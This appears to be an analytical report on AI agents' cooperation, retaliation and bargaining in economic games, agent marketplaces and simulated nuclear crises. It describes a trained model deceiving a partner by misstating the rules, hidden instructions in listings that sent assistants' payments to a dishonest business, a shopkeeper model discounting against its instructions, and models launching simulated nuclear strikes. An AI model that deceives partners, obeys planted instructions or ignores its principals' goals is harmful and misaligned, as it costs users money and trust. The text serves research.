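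The pair does best if both players are honest about their hands and the winner takes all ten coins. Since the winning hand changes from round to round, each then averages 50 points per round. If both always ask for everything, each gets five coins, which are worth 50 points to the winner and 5 to the loser, so each averages 27.5.

A player who always asks for ten coins gets at least five, whatever his partner does. Anyone earning less than 27.5 points per round would therefore earn more by retaliating, and retaliating carries no penalty.

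After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B. Averaged over three training runs, the small model's earnings rose and GPT-OSS-120B's fell. It did this partly by misstating the rules. For example, when GPT-OSS-120B held rock and the small model held scissors, the small model would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. In the conversation that Piche and colleagues examine, its reasoning dealt with arithmetic and didn't address whether its partner was lying.

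Another opponent learned to exploit GPT-5 nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, after about 150 training steps, though Piche and colleagues could afford only one run. That run took about 56 hours on a single graphics processor and cost about $300 in fees, so an attacker wouldn't need many resources.

Developers could also create an exploitative model unintentionally. Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to maximise their own earnings against copies of themselves. All of them became greedy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in two games about dividing goods. A company that trained its sales agent on profit alone might get a similar result.

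### An opponent that retaliates

Piche and colleagues also trained agents to reciprocate, using Advantage Alignment. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it turned out better than average for the learner. Advantage Alignment adds a term that multiplies how well the action turned out for the partner by how well the learner has recently been doing. This reinforces actions that help the partner when the learner has been doing well, and actions that hurt the partner when it has been doing badly.

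The resulting agents play roughly tit-for-tat. In one example, an agent defects after its partner does and cooperates again when its partner does. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with the extra term averaged 2.96 points per round, compared with 1 point without it, which is the payoff for mutual defection.

When Piche and colleagues trained a new opponent against these fixed agents, it learned to cooperate, on average across eight runs. This is the best evidence that negative reciprocity protects a model, because the opponent could have learned any strategy and cooperation was still the most profitable one it found.

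The protection has limits. Two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents, and the method failed in all three attempts on a model from another family. The successful agents also took some advantage of partners who always cooperated. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce robust cooperation in the other two games, even though the instructions defined defection.

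### Deception and failure to retaliate

GPT-OSS-120B's losses don't show that the model was reluctant to punish. A player who wrongly believes that his partner has the winning hand gives up the coins for the same reason an honest cooperator does, so he isn't knowingly tolerating unfairness. Seeing the hands and requests after the round would normally expose a lie, but not if he still believes that scissors beat rock.

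In Split No-Comm, another of Piche and colleagues' games, two players divide hats, books and balls. Neither can lie, because both see what each item is worth to the other and they can't send messages. A program that always cooperated earned 68.3 points per round against one that always asked for everything, while the greedy program earned 141.7. Two greedy programs playing each other earned 82.5 each. The reciprocating agents earned 82.0 against the greedy program, so retaliating recovered nearly all the points that the cooperative program lost by failing to retaliate.

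Failing to retaliate is therefore enough to make a player exploitable, although the victim in that game was a fixed program rather than a language model. Piche and colleagues report attacks on GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano only for Trust-and-Split. Running the same attacks in Split No-Comm would show how much an opponent can take from these models without deceiving them.

Retaliation may also protect against deception. A lie that wins coins in one round is worth less if the victim notices that it has done badly and asks for everything in the next. This may be why the reciprocating agents resisted their opponent. But unlike GPT-OSS-120B, they had also trained on the game, so they may just have understood the rules better.

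### A shop that gave things away

In 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for a month and gave discounts freely. The discounts went against its instructions. According to the prompt quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, the model's task was to generate profits, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

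Lack of punishment didn't cause these losses. Punishing means turning down a profitable deal because it is unfair, but employees talked the shopkeeper into selling tungsten cubes for much less than they cost. Refusing a sale like that is easier than punishing, since even a pure payoff maximiser would do it.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on a second phase with newer models, better tools and branches in New York and London. Loss-making weeks became rare. The shop gained a "CEO", another Claude model meant to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the CEO approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it denied, and refunds tripled. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite the CEO. A more useful change was a procedure that made the shopkeeper research prices and delivery times before quoting them.

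The remaining failures mostly involved credulity and poor judgment. One employee persuaded the shopkeeper, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular CEO name. When another employee reported thefts from the fridge, the shopkeeper's response was confrontational but impractical. It proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although nobody knew who they were, and then tried to hire the employee who had reported the thefts as a security officer for $10 an hour.

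Anthropic suspects that many of the problems arise because models are trained to be helpful, and so do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". This fits the conjecture that alignment training makes models accommodating, but Anthropic didn't compare models with different training to test it. A better test of reluctance to punish would be whether the shopkeeper refused favours to customers who had tricked it before. Anthropic's account of the second phase describes no such refusals.

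### Agents that trade with other agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which assistant agents bought restaurant meals or contractors' services from agents representing businesses. Each assistant had instructions to find a business that met all of its customer's requirements at the lowest price.

The assistants accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. A business in such a market gains more by answering quickly than by charging less. The assistants also chose worse when they had more options. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by about 4% with GPT-4o and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

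False advertising also misled some assistants. Bansal and colleagues added fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions to business descriptions. The hidden instructions often caused GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to send every payment to the dishonest business, while almost none of the tricks worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

None of this involves reluctance to punish. The market was static, so assistants had no record of past dealings to respond to. They lost by failing to compare offers and by trusting what they read. An assistant that accepts the first offer resembles a responder who accepts any ultimatum offer, since both give the other side little reason to improve the terms, but the assistant, unlike the responder, could have asked another business.

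In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of 100 dollars. The agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars. In two parallel versions of the market, which didn't lead to real exchanges, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as an agent.

Employees with the smaller model, Haiku, got worse prices. For the same item, an Opus seller got 2.68 dollars more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid 2.45 dollars less than a Haiku buyer. These are large differences in a market where the median price was 12 dollars. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for 65 dollars and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for 38. The employees didn't seem to notice, since they rated deals by the two models as equally fair.

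Differences in willingness to punish probably don't explain this gap. In Affonso's repeated games, both models almost always retaliated, and Haiku was the less cooperative of the two, so its worse prices don't come from being nicer. Haiku probably bargains less well. When selling a lab-grown ruby, for example, it asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35, while Opus asked for $60 and let competing buyers raise the price to $65.

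Telling agents to be tough didn't help much either. Aggressive sellers got about 6 dollars more per item, but their asking prices were also about 26 dollars higher. After Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, aggressive instructions had no significant effect, and aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less.

Affonso's results also suggest that how readily a model cooperates is largely separate from how hard it bargains. In games where two players each demand a share of a sum, models playing each other demanded between 32% and 51%, and the more cooperative models didn't demand less. A model that readily cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma therefore isn't necessarily easy to exploit in a price negotiation.

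### What can replace punishment

In most markets, people respond to a bad seller by going to another one, and rarely punish the seller at their own expense. Leaving can deter exploitation as effectively as retaliation can, as long as the exploiter has trouble finding new partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector whose partner then leaves earns 5 points instead of 3 in that one round. After that, he earns 1 point per round if nobody else will cooperate with him, but 5 if he finds a trusting new partner every time.

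This could be a particular problem for language models, because thousands of users may rely on copies of the same one. If those copies don't share information, a seller who cheats one can use the same trick on the next. Walking away therefore works much better with a reputation system that warns the other copies. Models can use such warnings. Even the instruction-tuned models that Jung and colleagues tested cooperated considerably more with partners who had good reputation scores.

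Contracts and procedures can also remove the opportunity to cheat. In the second phase of Project Vend, the shopkeeper gained a tool for collecting payment before it ordered an item. A shop that collects payment in advance doesn't need to punish customers for not paying. But prepayment doesn't help an agent that agrees to a bad price.

In a one-shot deal, accepting a low offer may be what the user wants. If he will never deal with the proposer again, a rejection gets him nothing except perhaps some satisfaction. Few people would want an agent to turn down money on their behalf, without asking them first, to teach a stranger to be fair.

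Accepting a low offer can be best for each user but bad for users as a group. Suppose many users rely on a model that accepts any offer, and proposers know this, so they offer each user 1 unit out of 10. If the model instead refused anything below 4 and proposers knew it, every user would get 4. But once a proposer has offered 1, the user gets more if their copy of the model accepts.

A developer could solve this by setting one minimum offer for all copies, but users benefit only if enough proposers adjust. If a share f of proposers raise their offers to 4 and the rest keep offering 1, which the model now rejects, users get 4f on average instead of 1. They gain if more than a quarter of proposers adjust. A seller with plenty of other customers might not adjust at all, and then users of the stricter model would lose deals they wanted.

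### How people judge a model that rejects an offer

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, found little sign that people would consider it presumptuous for a model to reject a person's offer, which is another worry a developer might have. They asked a representative US sample of 1,505 people how socially appropriate it is to reject each possible offer in an ultimatum game over 10 units. Some participants judged rejections by a person, and others judged rejections by a language model that a person had delegated the decision to. Participants could earn a bonus by giving the most common answer, so the ratings measure what they thought other people would consider appropriate.

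Niszczota and Antoniou had predicted that participants would rate rejections by a model as less appropriate than rejections by a human. Across all offers, the ratings didn't differ significantly (p = 0.171). For offers of 0 to 2 units, participants rated a model's rejection slightly lower, by about 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the differences weren't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Since the lowest offers are the ones responders usually reject, people may still slightly disapprove of models that punish unfairness.

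People seem to judge a model's division of money more strictly than a person's. In a separate experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated how appropriate each possible split in a dictator game was. They rated eight of the 11 splits, including the equal split, as less appropriate when a model chose them on a person's behalf than when the person chose them directly.

These results suggest that social disapproval wouldn't stop developers from building models that reject unfair offers. But the participants were outsiders when they judged the rejections. A user who learns that his own agent turned down money may be less understanding, especially if he never told it to care about fairness.

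## Whether reluctance to punish reduces conflict

A little forgiveness can stop a mistake from leading to repeated retaliation, but a group that never retaliates is safe only while all its members cooperate. Both effects appear in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2 never used nuclear weapons when it played against itself, but it lost all four of its open-ended games against other models.

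### How one mistake becomes a feud

Suppose Anna and Ben both play tit-for-tat in a long prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Without mistakes, they always cooperate and earn 3 points each per round. Now suppose each move has a 1% chance of being the opposite of what the player intended.

Sooner or later, Anna defects by mistake while Ben cooperates. In the next round, Ben copies her defection and Anna copies his cooperation. They then take turns exploiting each other until one of them makes another mistake. If the player due to defect cooperates instead, both go back to cooperating. If the player due to cooperate defects instead, both keep defecting until another mistake restarts the alternation.

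These two mistakes are equally likely, so in the long run Anna and Ben both cooperate in a quarter of the rounds, both defect in another quarter, and take turns exploiting each other in the remaining half. Each player therefore averages (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4, or 2.25 points per round. If mistakes are rarer, the players take longer to reach this average, but it doesn't change. At an error rate of 1%, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average, so most ten-round experiments would end before the problem appeared.

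Now suppose that each player has a forgiveness rate of q. After Anna's mistake, Ben forgives her with probability q, in which case no feud starts. If he retaliates, Anna has the same chance of forgiving him in the next round. When q is 20%, a single mistake leads to about four more rounds in which one player exploits the other. When q is one third, it leads to about two.

| Forgiveness rate | Average points per round with 1% errors |
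|---|---|
| 0% (tit-for-tat) | 2.25 |
| 5% | 2.83 |
| 10% | 2.91 |
| 20% | 2.95 |
| 33% | 2.97 |

Most of the gain comes from the first 5 or 10 percentage points, and a partner can't profit from deliberate defections until the rate reaches about a third.

Many current models may forgive too little to benefit from it. Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner defected. Two players with those rates would end up cooperating in about 38% of rounds and earning 2.0 points each. If they forgave 25% of defections, they would cooperate in about 78% of rounds and earn 2.7 points, and a partner still couldn't gain by defecting. This calculation is as rough as the earlier ones based on Affonso's rates. Repeated retaliation would fit the falling cooperation in *Coopshift*'s long games, though Liu and colleagues couldn't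 confirm the cause.

Costly punishment can also start feuds. If one player pays 1 unit to remove 3 from another, and the other does the same in return, each has lost 4 units. In 2008, the economist Nikos Nikiforakis let people in a public goods game punish those who had punished them. They retaliated against about a quarter of punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, contributions collapsed, and the groups earned less than groups that couldn't punish.

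Punishment can still leave players better off when they can't easily retaliate and the game is long enough. Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds, also in 2008, and found that punishment clearly raised earnings in the longer games. Once players expected others to punish free riding, they rarely had to punish anyone.

### Groups without punishers

Suppose the members of a large group meet in pairs for long prisoner's dilemmas. Some always cooperate and the others play tit-for-tat, so everyone earns 3 points per round. A newcomer who always defects earns 5 points per round against the unconditional cooperators and about 1 against the tit-for-tat players. If a share s of the group plays tit-for-tat, he averages about 5 − 4s, which is more than 3 when s is below one half. The group can therefore include some members who never retaliate, but if they make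 up more than half of it, defecting earns more than cooperating.

Nothing keeps the share of retaliators above that level. As long as everyone cooperates, unconditional cooperators earn just as much as tit-for-tat players and could gradually replace them. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes unconditional cooperators as second-order free riders, because they cooperate but leave the punishing to others.

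Vallinder and Hughes also tested whether groups of models develop norms against free riding. Each group had 12 agents running on the same model, and each agent started with 10 units. In every round, half of the agents were donors, who could give any part of their units to a partner, and the partner received double that amount. No pair met twice, so the partner couldn't repay the gift. But a donor could see how much its partner had given in the previous round, and how generous the recipient of that gift had been before. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations, and Vallinder and Hughes did five runs per model.

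Only the Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups became reliably more generous over the generations, and only in three of the five runs. In those three runs, the first generation gave away at least 50% of its units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but they fit the idea that a group's success depends on how cooperative its members are at the start.

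Claude's agents did treat stingy partners worse, though mildly. One strategy from the tenth generation opens by giving 62% and still gives about a quarter to a partner who has given nothing. The smaller gift is a form of negative reciprocity, and giving less leaves the donor richer.

In a second version of the game, donors could also spend units to destroy twice as many of their partner's. Gemini 1.5 Flash punished in 14.29% of encounters, and its groups ended up much poorer than they did without this option. GPT-4o punished in 1.65% of encounters, and its groups' wealth changed little. Claude 3.5 Sonnet punished in 0.06%, and its groups ended up somewhat richer.

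Claude's five runs contained about 7,200 encounters, so a punishment rate of 0.06% means about four punishments, which can't have made the groups richer by themselves. The threat of punishment might have made them richer, since the prompt warned agents that others could punish them. But the runs varied so much that the increase may be due to chance.

The groups that punished most did worst, which supports restraint, but each group contained only copies of one model, and no defector joined from outside. Results can differ in mixed groups. In Li and Shirado's mixed groups, o1 tended to earn more than the more cooperative GPT-4o.

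### Reporting defectors instead of punishing them

People also control free riders by talking about them. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave groups of models this milder sanction in another donation game. A donor decides whether to give up an amount c so that a stranger gains a larger amount b. The recipient then posts a message about the donor to the whole group, in one of five tones ranging from praise to criticism. Posting does not reduce the recipient's payoff.

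Gossip can make giving worthwhile even for a selfish agent, because donors become recipients in the next round. If others help only agents with a good record, a donor who gives up c points now receives b points one round later. If the agent values next round's points at a fraction γ of this round's, giving is worthwhile when γb is at least c. If nobody acts on the gossip, giving brings no later benefit, so a group can also get stuck with everyone refusing to give.

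Zhu and colleagues told the agents to maximise their own long-term earnings and ran each condition five times. The table shows how often donors gave in games with no fixed end.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 0% | 100% |
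| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |

Gossip raised cooperation in every model, though the figures for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen are uncertain because their results varied widely between runs. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the gossip messages with a bare 0 or 1, cooperation dropped sharply unless they also told the agents which number was good. Even then, several models cooperated less than they did with full messages.

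After a donor refused to give, the models that Zhu and colleagues class as chat models mostly posted neutral comments, while those they class as reasoning models mostly criticised the donor. This fits the hypothesis unusually well, since chat models seem reluctant to rebuke a defector even when doing so wouldn't lower their own payoff. However, the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the two types, because Zhu and colleagues count Kimi-K2-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-Instruct as reasoning models, and "Instruct" usually marks an instruction-tuned model.

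The chat models' politeness did little harm. Three of the four gave at least 94% of the time when there was gossip, perhaps because even a neutral report that somebody refused to give is enough to warn the next donor.

Zhu and colleagues also added defectors to the groups. When one agent always defected and posted nothing, the others helped it less and less as they gained experience with it. In another test, two agents always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than these two, partly because they checked gossip against their own experience.

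Gossip still relies on negative reciprocity, because someone has to refuse to help the defector. Unlike costly punishment, though, refusing saves the donor c. Gossip may therefore suit models that withdraw cooperation readily but seldom pay to punish in groups. But a false report can lead others to refuse help to an innocent agent, and Zhu and colleagues found that agents sometimes criticise donors who gave.

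### Crises before and after alignment training

If alignment training makes models reluctant to punish, it might also make them less likely to start or escalate a war. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the most relevant comparison because it tested both GPT-4 and its base model, GPT-4-Base.

Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of one model each run a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Some countries wanted to change the world order and others to preserve it. Every day, each agent sent messages and took up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers told the agents in the prompt that these actions would have real-world consequences. They ran each of three scenarios ten times per model: a neutral one, one that began after one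 country had invaded another, and one that began after a cyberattack.

The escalation score in the table adds 60 points for a nuclear action, 28 for other violence, 12 for non-violent escalation and 4 for posturing, and subtracts 2 for de-escalation. The other columns show percentages of all actions.

| Model | Violent, neutral scenario | Violent, after an invasion | Nuclear, neutral scenario | Escalation score, neutral scenario |
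|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.00% | 0.09% | 0.00% | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.55% | 0.21% | 20.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0.26% | 0.00% | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-70B Chat | 2.58% | 4.81% | 0.20% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.65% | 6.36% | 7.08% | 19.1 |

GPT-4 was far less violent than GPT-4-Base, which suggests that alignment training reduces extreme violence. But the base model may have been confused rather than aggressive. A player choosing at random among the 27 actions would pick one of the two nuclear actions 7.4% of the time, which is close to GPT-4-Base's rate of nuclear attacks. GPT-4-Base justified one attack by saying that many countries have nuclear weapons and adding, "We have it! Let's use it."

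Alignment training also didn't make models peaceful in general. GPT-3.5 had a slightly higher escalation score than GPT-4-Base because it took about twice as many actions, many of them escalatory but not violent. All five models built up their militaries, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days. Rivera and colleagues suggest that models may have learned this from writing on international relations, which focuses more on how conflicts escalate than how they end.

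We can learn little about punishment from these results. In the neutral scenario, no country has done anything to punish at the start. An opening invasion made three of the four aligned models somewhat more violent and GPT-3.5 less violent, but the figures average over all eight countries, so we can't tell whether the invaded country itself retaliated.

### Restraint in simulated nuclear crises

Payne had newer models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both leaders announced a move and then secretly chose one, which could differ from the one they announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for 21 games in total. Some scenarios had a deadline, and the others could last up to 40 turns.

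| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |

The wins exclude games that a model played against itself.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception must be GPT-5.2's game against itself, because neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert, in 40 turns. Two restrained players can therefore avoid a spiral of escalation, although this is a single game and one side slowly lost territory throughout. Claude's game against itself, by contrast, ended in a knockout after seven turns.

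The same behavior made GPT-5.2 lose every open-ended game against less restrained opponents. It usually did what it announced, and its announced actions were mild, so its rivals learned that they could escalate safely. In a private assessment during one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent might be "interpreting restraint as weakness", but it stayed restrained.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them and won six of the eight it played against rivals, some of which had begun to predict restraint. Payne acknowledges that these games also used different scenarios, which may have contributed to the change.

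Retaliation didn't bring peace either. After one side took a nuclear action, which includes threats and signalling, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time, and after one side used nuclear weapons, only 18%. Payne's game also had accidents, which made a nuclear-level move more severe than the model had chosen, and at least one happened in 86% of games. As in Anna and Ben's game, the opponent saw only the move and not the intention behind it.

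Payne suggests that training on human feedback taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation unless defeat was otherwise certain, but says he can't prove this from outside OpenAI. The explanation also has to account for Claude and Gemini, whose developers train them on human preferences too. Claude escalated most successfully in open-ended games, even though later Claude models repaid cooperation most reliably in Affonso's experiment.

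### Why crises differ from money games

Payne's rules reward escalation. Each turn, territory shifts towards the side that chose the more severe move, and the shift grows with the gap between the moves. One side's gain is the other's loss, so two leaders gain nothing jointly by staying calm, whereas two players in a prisoner's dilemma both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. *AI Goes Nuclear* (2026), a news summary, reports that a senior researcher at the RAND Corporation also questioned whether the design encouraged escalation.

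Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. Payne finds this puzzling, but the rules may explain it, because giving up territory earns a player nothing. The result also need not conflict with the ultimatum game, where many models accept very little, since a payoff maximiser would both refuse to concede territory and accept a low offer. A better test of forbearance would be to give both sides points for every turn without fighting and see whether the models still refused to concede.

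Payne's accident rule also makes the models look more extreme than their choices were. Gemini deliberately chose one of the three strategic nuclear wars. The other two happened when accidents turned GPT-5.2's lesser attacks or threats into all-out war. The LessWrong forum post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that Payne nevertheless describes GPT-5.2 as willing to go that far. It adds that the game ended immediately in both cases, so nobody could respond to the news that the war was an accident.

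The models also played characters. One leader was cautious but worried about looking weak, while the other was unpredictable, had a high tolerance for risk and had staked his reputation on challenging the established order. Some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Such descriptions work like persona prompts and may have made all three models more aggressive. They can't explain the differences between the models, since each model played both leaders and kept its style.

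Other designs produce less violence. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. They expected escalation, based on the results of Payne and of Rivera and colleagues. In their first game, the two countries staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war over several turns.

The name of a country can change what a model does. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes an informal test in which an enemy is about to kill 1,000 of the model's civilians, and the model can prevent this only with a strike that kills 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 trials when those civilians were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. It struck in 10 of 12 trials when it led the United States against China, but never when it led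 China against the United States. Fitoussi didn't find this difference in Claude Opus 5.5. The samples are small, but a general reluctance to harm others wouldn't produce such a pattern.

In practice, a model is more likely to advise a leader than to be one. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. In the studies by Payne and by Rivera and colleagues, models made the decisions themselves, but some models bargain much harder as advisers than for themselves. So a model that shows restraint as a simulated president might still give a real president aggressive advice.
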